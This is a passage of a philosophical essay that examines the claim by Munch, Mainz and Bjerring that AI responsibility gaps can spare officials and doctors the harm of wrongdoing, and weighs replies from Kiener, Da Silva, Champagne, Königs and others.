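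Danaher's argument gives no reason to wish that a machine had handled the application. The family had a right to the money, so the official did not face a dilemma, and she has no guilt to be spared. It would be different if there had been money for only one of two equally needy families.

Mainz and colleagues hold that the refusal makes the official's own life a little worse, even though she will never know. Leaving the decision to an AI system would have spared her this harm but would not have helped the family.

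Gogoshin would probably be more interested in why nobody noticed. Perhaps the office has no system for checking refusals, or the officials are afraid to report each other's mistakes. Replacing them with a machine would not get the family their money unless someone checked the machine's refusals too.

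## Where the argument can be challenged, and how it has been received

If wrongly refusing a family makes an official's life worse, correctly helping one should presumably make it better. An AI system that takes over her job removes both the harm and the benefit. Mainz and colleagues call this the Symmetry Objection. They answer it and an objection about paternalism in more detail than the doubt that responsibility gaps exist.

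### The good of deciding rightly

Mainz and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that doing right is good for the person who does it. But they doubt that it benefits the person as much as doing wrong harms them. Imagine that you screen job applications. In one scenario, you process two and get both right. In another, you process four, get three right, and reject a qualified candidate because of racial prejudice. If each right decision were worth +10 to you and each wrong one −10, both scenarios would add up to +20 and you should have no preference between them. Mainz and colleagues think it is natural to prefer the first, so avoiding wrongdoing seems to matter more than doing right.

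Someone could have this preference for the candidate's sake, since the prejudice harms a candidate in one scenario and nobody in the other. Tadros avoids this problem in his school example, where Jeff gets hurt wherever the boys sit. The preference also shows very little about how much worse wrongdoing is. If the racist rejection counted for −11 instead of −10, the four applications would total +19, and you would already have reason to prefer the two.

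Mainz and colleagues then suppose that right and wrong decisions do have equal weight, and that the officials and the AI system are each right in only 4 cases out of 10. For the officials they calculate

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2.

Nobody is responsible for the AI system's decisions, so its value on this scale is 0, which is better than −2. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring present −2 as the total for ten decisions, but it is the average per decision. The correct total is −20, which is still below 0, so the error does not affect the comparison.

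Munch, Mainz and Bjerring admit that being right 4 times in 10 is extremely bad and, fortunately, unlikely in many contexts. If the officials only had to say yes or no, the government could get more decisions right by tossing a coin. The example therefore doesn't show what happens in an office that usually gets things right.

Mainz and colleagues do not work this out, but it follows from their assumptions. Suppose that officials decide rightly with probability *p*, that a right decision is worth *v* to the official, and that a wrong one costs her *w*. On average, each decision is then worth *pv* − (1 − *p*)*w* to her. The gap is better for the officials only if this is below zero, which means that

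*w*/*v* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Share of decisions that are right | How many times as bad a wrong decision must be as a right one is good |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 90% | more than 9 |
| 99% | more than 99 |

At 90% accuracy there are nine right decisions for every wrong one, so the wrong one has to outweigh all nine combined. The job applications example supports only the claim that a wrong decision outweighs a single right one.

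The condition covers only non-derivative value. It leaves out blame, punishment and guilt, which would count in favour of the gap, and praise and pride in one's work, which would count against it. The condition also treats every error as wrongdoing. If half the errors in an office with 90% accuracy are innocent, only one decision in twenty is a culpable mistake, and the required ratio rises to 18.

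On the other hand, approving a straightforward application may do very little to make an official's life go better. Mainz and colleagues suggest that a correct decision often matters mainly because it avoids a wrong one. If so, *v* is close to zero, and the gap can be better even when the officials are very accurate. This is plausible for routine paperwork but much less so for medicine. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) point out that responsibility includes credit as well as blame, so one can ask who deserves credit when a patient recovers. A surgeon might reasonably think that the lives she has saved matter more to how her own life has gone than an occasional careless mistake.

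A simpler answer would be that the argument only claims to give a pro tanto reason for automation. Losing the good of deciding rightly counts against automation without cancelling that reason. That is true, but if the loss were usually bigger than the gain, a government that cared about its officials' lives would usually have more reason to let them decide.

### Doctors who want to keep their jobs

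Mainz and colleagues consider a government that replaces all doctors with AI systems to keep the doctors from doing wrong. They expect the doctors would complain of paternalism, because the government would be taking away their jobs for their own good.

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring reply that this objection does not affect their claim about value. Perhaps nobody should dismiss doctors for such a reason, but it could still be good that fewer people were responsible for wrongdoing. If a hospital automated its decisions to make them faster or more accurate, the responsibility gap would be a further advantage.

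This is a good defence of the claim that something about the gap is valuable, but a weaker defence of the claim that the government has a *reason* to create one. Mainz and colleagues assume that opponents of paternalism will accept that the government has this reason and deny only that it is decisive. A stricter opponent might say that a competent adult's own good gives other people no reason at all to override her choices.

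The objection hardly applies to Munch, Mainz and Bjerring's main case. The government is setting up a new scheme and has not hired anyone, so it overrides nobody's choice by not creating the posts. The objection does not help the racist recruiters Smith and Jones either, because the company can stop them for the applicants' sake.

Mainz and colleagues also point out that people often defend punishment as a deterrent partly because it helps potential offenders avoid wrongdoing. But deterrence leaves the decision to the person, whereas automation takes it away. They concede that this can be a real loss. Practising medicine skilfully may be valuable in itself, professional standards may depend on letting people make critical decisions and sometimes get them wrong, and many people find meaning in such work. A physician could "rightly feel insulted" if someone took this work from her to save her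 from errors.

### Whether responsibility disappears or moves

The argument works only if the AI system removes responsibility for wrongdoing, rather than just moving it to someone else. Mainz and colleagues concede that the government is plausibly at least partly responsible for what the system does, because it chose to install it. Several philosophers think this sort of responsibility leaves little or no gap.

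One of them is Peter Königs. According to Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), Königs thinks a gap can plausibly arise only if neither carelessness nor malice caused the harm. An engineer who should have done more to limit the risks of a self-driving car does not escape responsibility just because the car acts autonomously and unpredictably. Königs does not rule out gaps altogether, but he thinks people need not worry much about them.

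On this view, a government that barely tested its system would be responsible for the wrongful refusals, and only a careful government could create a gap. Mainz and colleagues can accept that, since they stipulate that the government could not reasonably have anticipated everything the system would do. But the benefit is then less certain in practice, because automation removes officials' opportunities to be careless while creating new ones for engineers, testers and ministers, whose mistakes may affect every applicant.

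Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates responsibility gaps. According to Da Silva's survey, Tigard thinks some apparent gaps come from looking only for someone to blame. Responsibility can also mean owing people reasons for what happened, and someone may owe a refused applicant an explanation even if nobody deserves blame. Da Silva replies that distinguishing several kinds of responsibility could equally well produce several kinds of gap.

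Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that in the supposed gap cases either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless. Mainz and colleagues reply that their argument would then be a reason to welcome blameless harm. This addresses only the second possibility, where nobody is a wrongdoer and the benefit remains even if the case is no longer called a responsibility gap. If a minister is indirectly responsible, there is still a wrongdoer, and Mainz and colleagues would have to show that this is less bad than having careless officials.

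In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) also argues that the concept itself is defective and should be replaced with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a problem with how control is distributed. If the government's system created only an epistemic gap, there might be a culpable person whom nobody could find. That person would be like the attacker in the version of Fight where the CCTV footage is corrupted. She would escape punishment, but on Mainz and colleagues' view her life would still be worse for what she did.

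Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible, not too few. By responsibility he means answerability, which roughly means that others can reasonably ask you to explain and justify what you did. He thinks you are answerable for a harm if you caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if you were not at fault.

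Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, not negligence. It would still be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to an answer, though it can be short. The driver might say only that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason remains when you fail to act on it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and didn't, you now have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had reason to prevent accidents, and since he failed, he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener says the argument is not conclusive, but he thinks strict answerability is the best explanation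 of what the driver owes.

With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software to speed a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and Kiener considers both Carol and Dan answerable for it. A real case would also involve testers, regulators, interface designers and others. Nobody could hold all of them to account in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

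If Kiener is right, the government's AI system does not leave a gap in answerability. But the lorry driver is not a wrongdoer, and Mainz and colleagues want to keep people from being responsible for *wrongdoing*. They could agree with Kiener and still think it better for ten people to be answerable without fault than for one official to be culpable. They would lose some of the derivative benefit, though, because explaining yourself to an angry family is unpleasant even if you are innocent, and Kiener thinks that people like Carol and Dan can fittingly feel regret.

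Kiener expects some readers to object that a gap in blame remains. He replies that a gap exists only if something is both missing and needed. Once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another, he doubts that they also need blame, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. His reply would help Mainz and colleagues by removing one of the main reasons for avoiding gaps.

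### What the people harmed can ask for

Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer. Lang and colleagues think cases like this leave responsibility gaps, which the people involved should fill by voluntarily taking responsibility. In their view, the hospital and its doctors should explain what happened and make amends, while the developers should anticipate errors and correct the system.

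Lang and colleagues argue that someone who refuses to take responsibility is not blameworthy but still acts wrongly. This is awkward for Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, because a gap that was supposed to prevent wrongdoing would create a new way for doctors and developers to do wrong. Because the refusal is blameless, it may not be the kind of wrongdoing that makes a life go worse. But a doctor who follows Lang and colleagues' recommendation will still have to tell a patient's family that he is sorry he failed the patient, so the gap spares him little.

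Da Silva is more selective. In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, he proposes that someone should fill a gap if it meets six conditions:

1. The harm is more than trivial. (A film rental system that occasionally overcharges people by a dollar does not qualify.)
2. The gap is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise.
3. Someone is able to address the harm.
4. Addressing it would achieve one of the purposes of responsibility, such as compensation or an apology.
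5. There is a particular person or organisation that others can fairly ask to do it.
6. There is no other acceptable way to achieve the same purpose.

The fifth condition protects people from becoming scapegoats. Da Silva imagines that regulators require a group of AI developers to name someone to take responsibility for a medical tool's errors, and that one team votes for its least popular member. He also thinks it unjust to make one developer liable for a tool that benefits many people, even if that developer contributed to it. He prefers a no-fault compensation scheme where one can pay the victims.

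A family that wrongly goes without financial aid has suffered more than a trivial harm, and the government can pay what it owes. If the family can get the money through an appeal or a public fund, nobody has to take responsibility for them to be paid. They may still want an apology, which a minister who chose the system could give.

None of this conflicts with a pro tanto claim. Under Da Silva's second condition, there can be reasons to let a gap arise, and Mainz and colleagues offer one. The minister who fills the gap would not become culpable, because on Da Silva's account she takes on only the tasks that would otherwise go undone. But she would bear some of the burdens that the gap was supposed to spare people.

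Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is by definition a problem, at least to some degree. He is responding to Königs, who accepts that gaps may exist but denies that they are a problem. Champagne compares this to accepting that there has been a calamity but denying that anything bad has happened. He reasons that being able to assign responsibility is good, partly because it discourages people from causing harm, so being unable to assign it must be bad.

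Even if Champagne is right that gaps are bad by definition, they can still have a good side. A flood is a calamity even if it leaves the fields more fertile. Champagne's argument would refute the view that gaps have no drawbacks, but Mainz and colleagues never claim this. They list several things that are bad about gaps and accept that it may be best to avoid them in most real cases.

His point about discouraging harm is a bigger problem for them. If developers expect nobody to hold them responsible, they may take less care. The system would then make more mistakes than Mainz and colleagues assume, and some would be the fault of careless developers, so trying to create a gap could produce new wrongdoers.

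### Citations and replies

Gogoshin cites the paper in a footnote, but nobody appears to have published a paper-length reply to it.

Other writers on the subject have overlooked the paper by Mainz and colleagues. Da Silva does not list it in his 2024 survey, and credits only Danaher with the view that gaps can be desirable. He says that philosophers rarely discuss other possibilities, such as gaps being bad in one respect but not overall, though Mainz and colleagues had discussed something very close to this the year before. Champagne does not list the paper either, although it bears directly on his claim that gaps are always a problem.

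The argument is also hard to classify. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides responses into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that gaps exist, some accept that they exist but think people need not be so concerned, and some accept that they exist and think people should be concerned. Mainz and colleagues stay neutral on whether gaps exist, and they see reasons both to avoid them and to want them.
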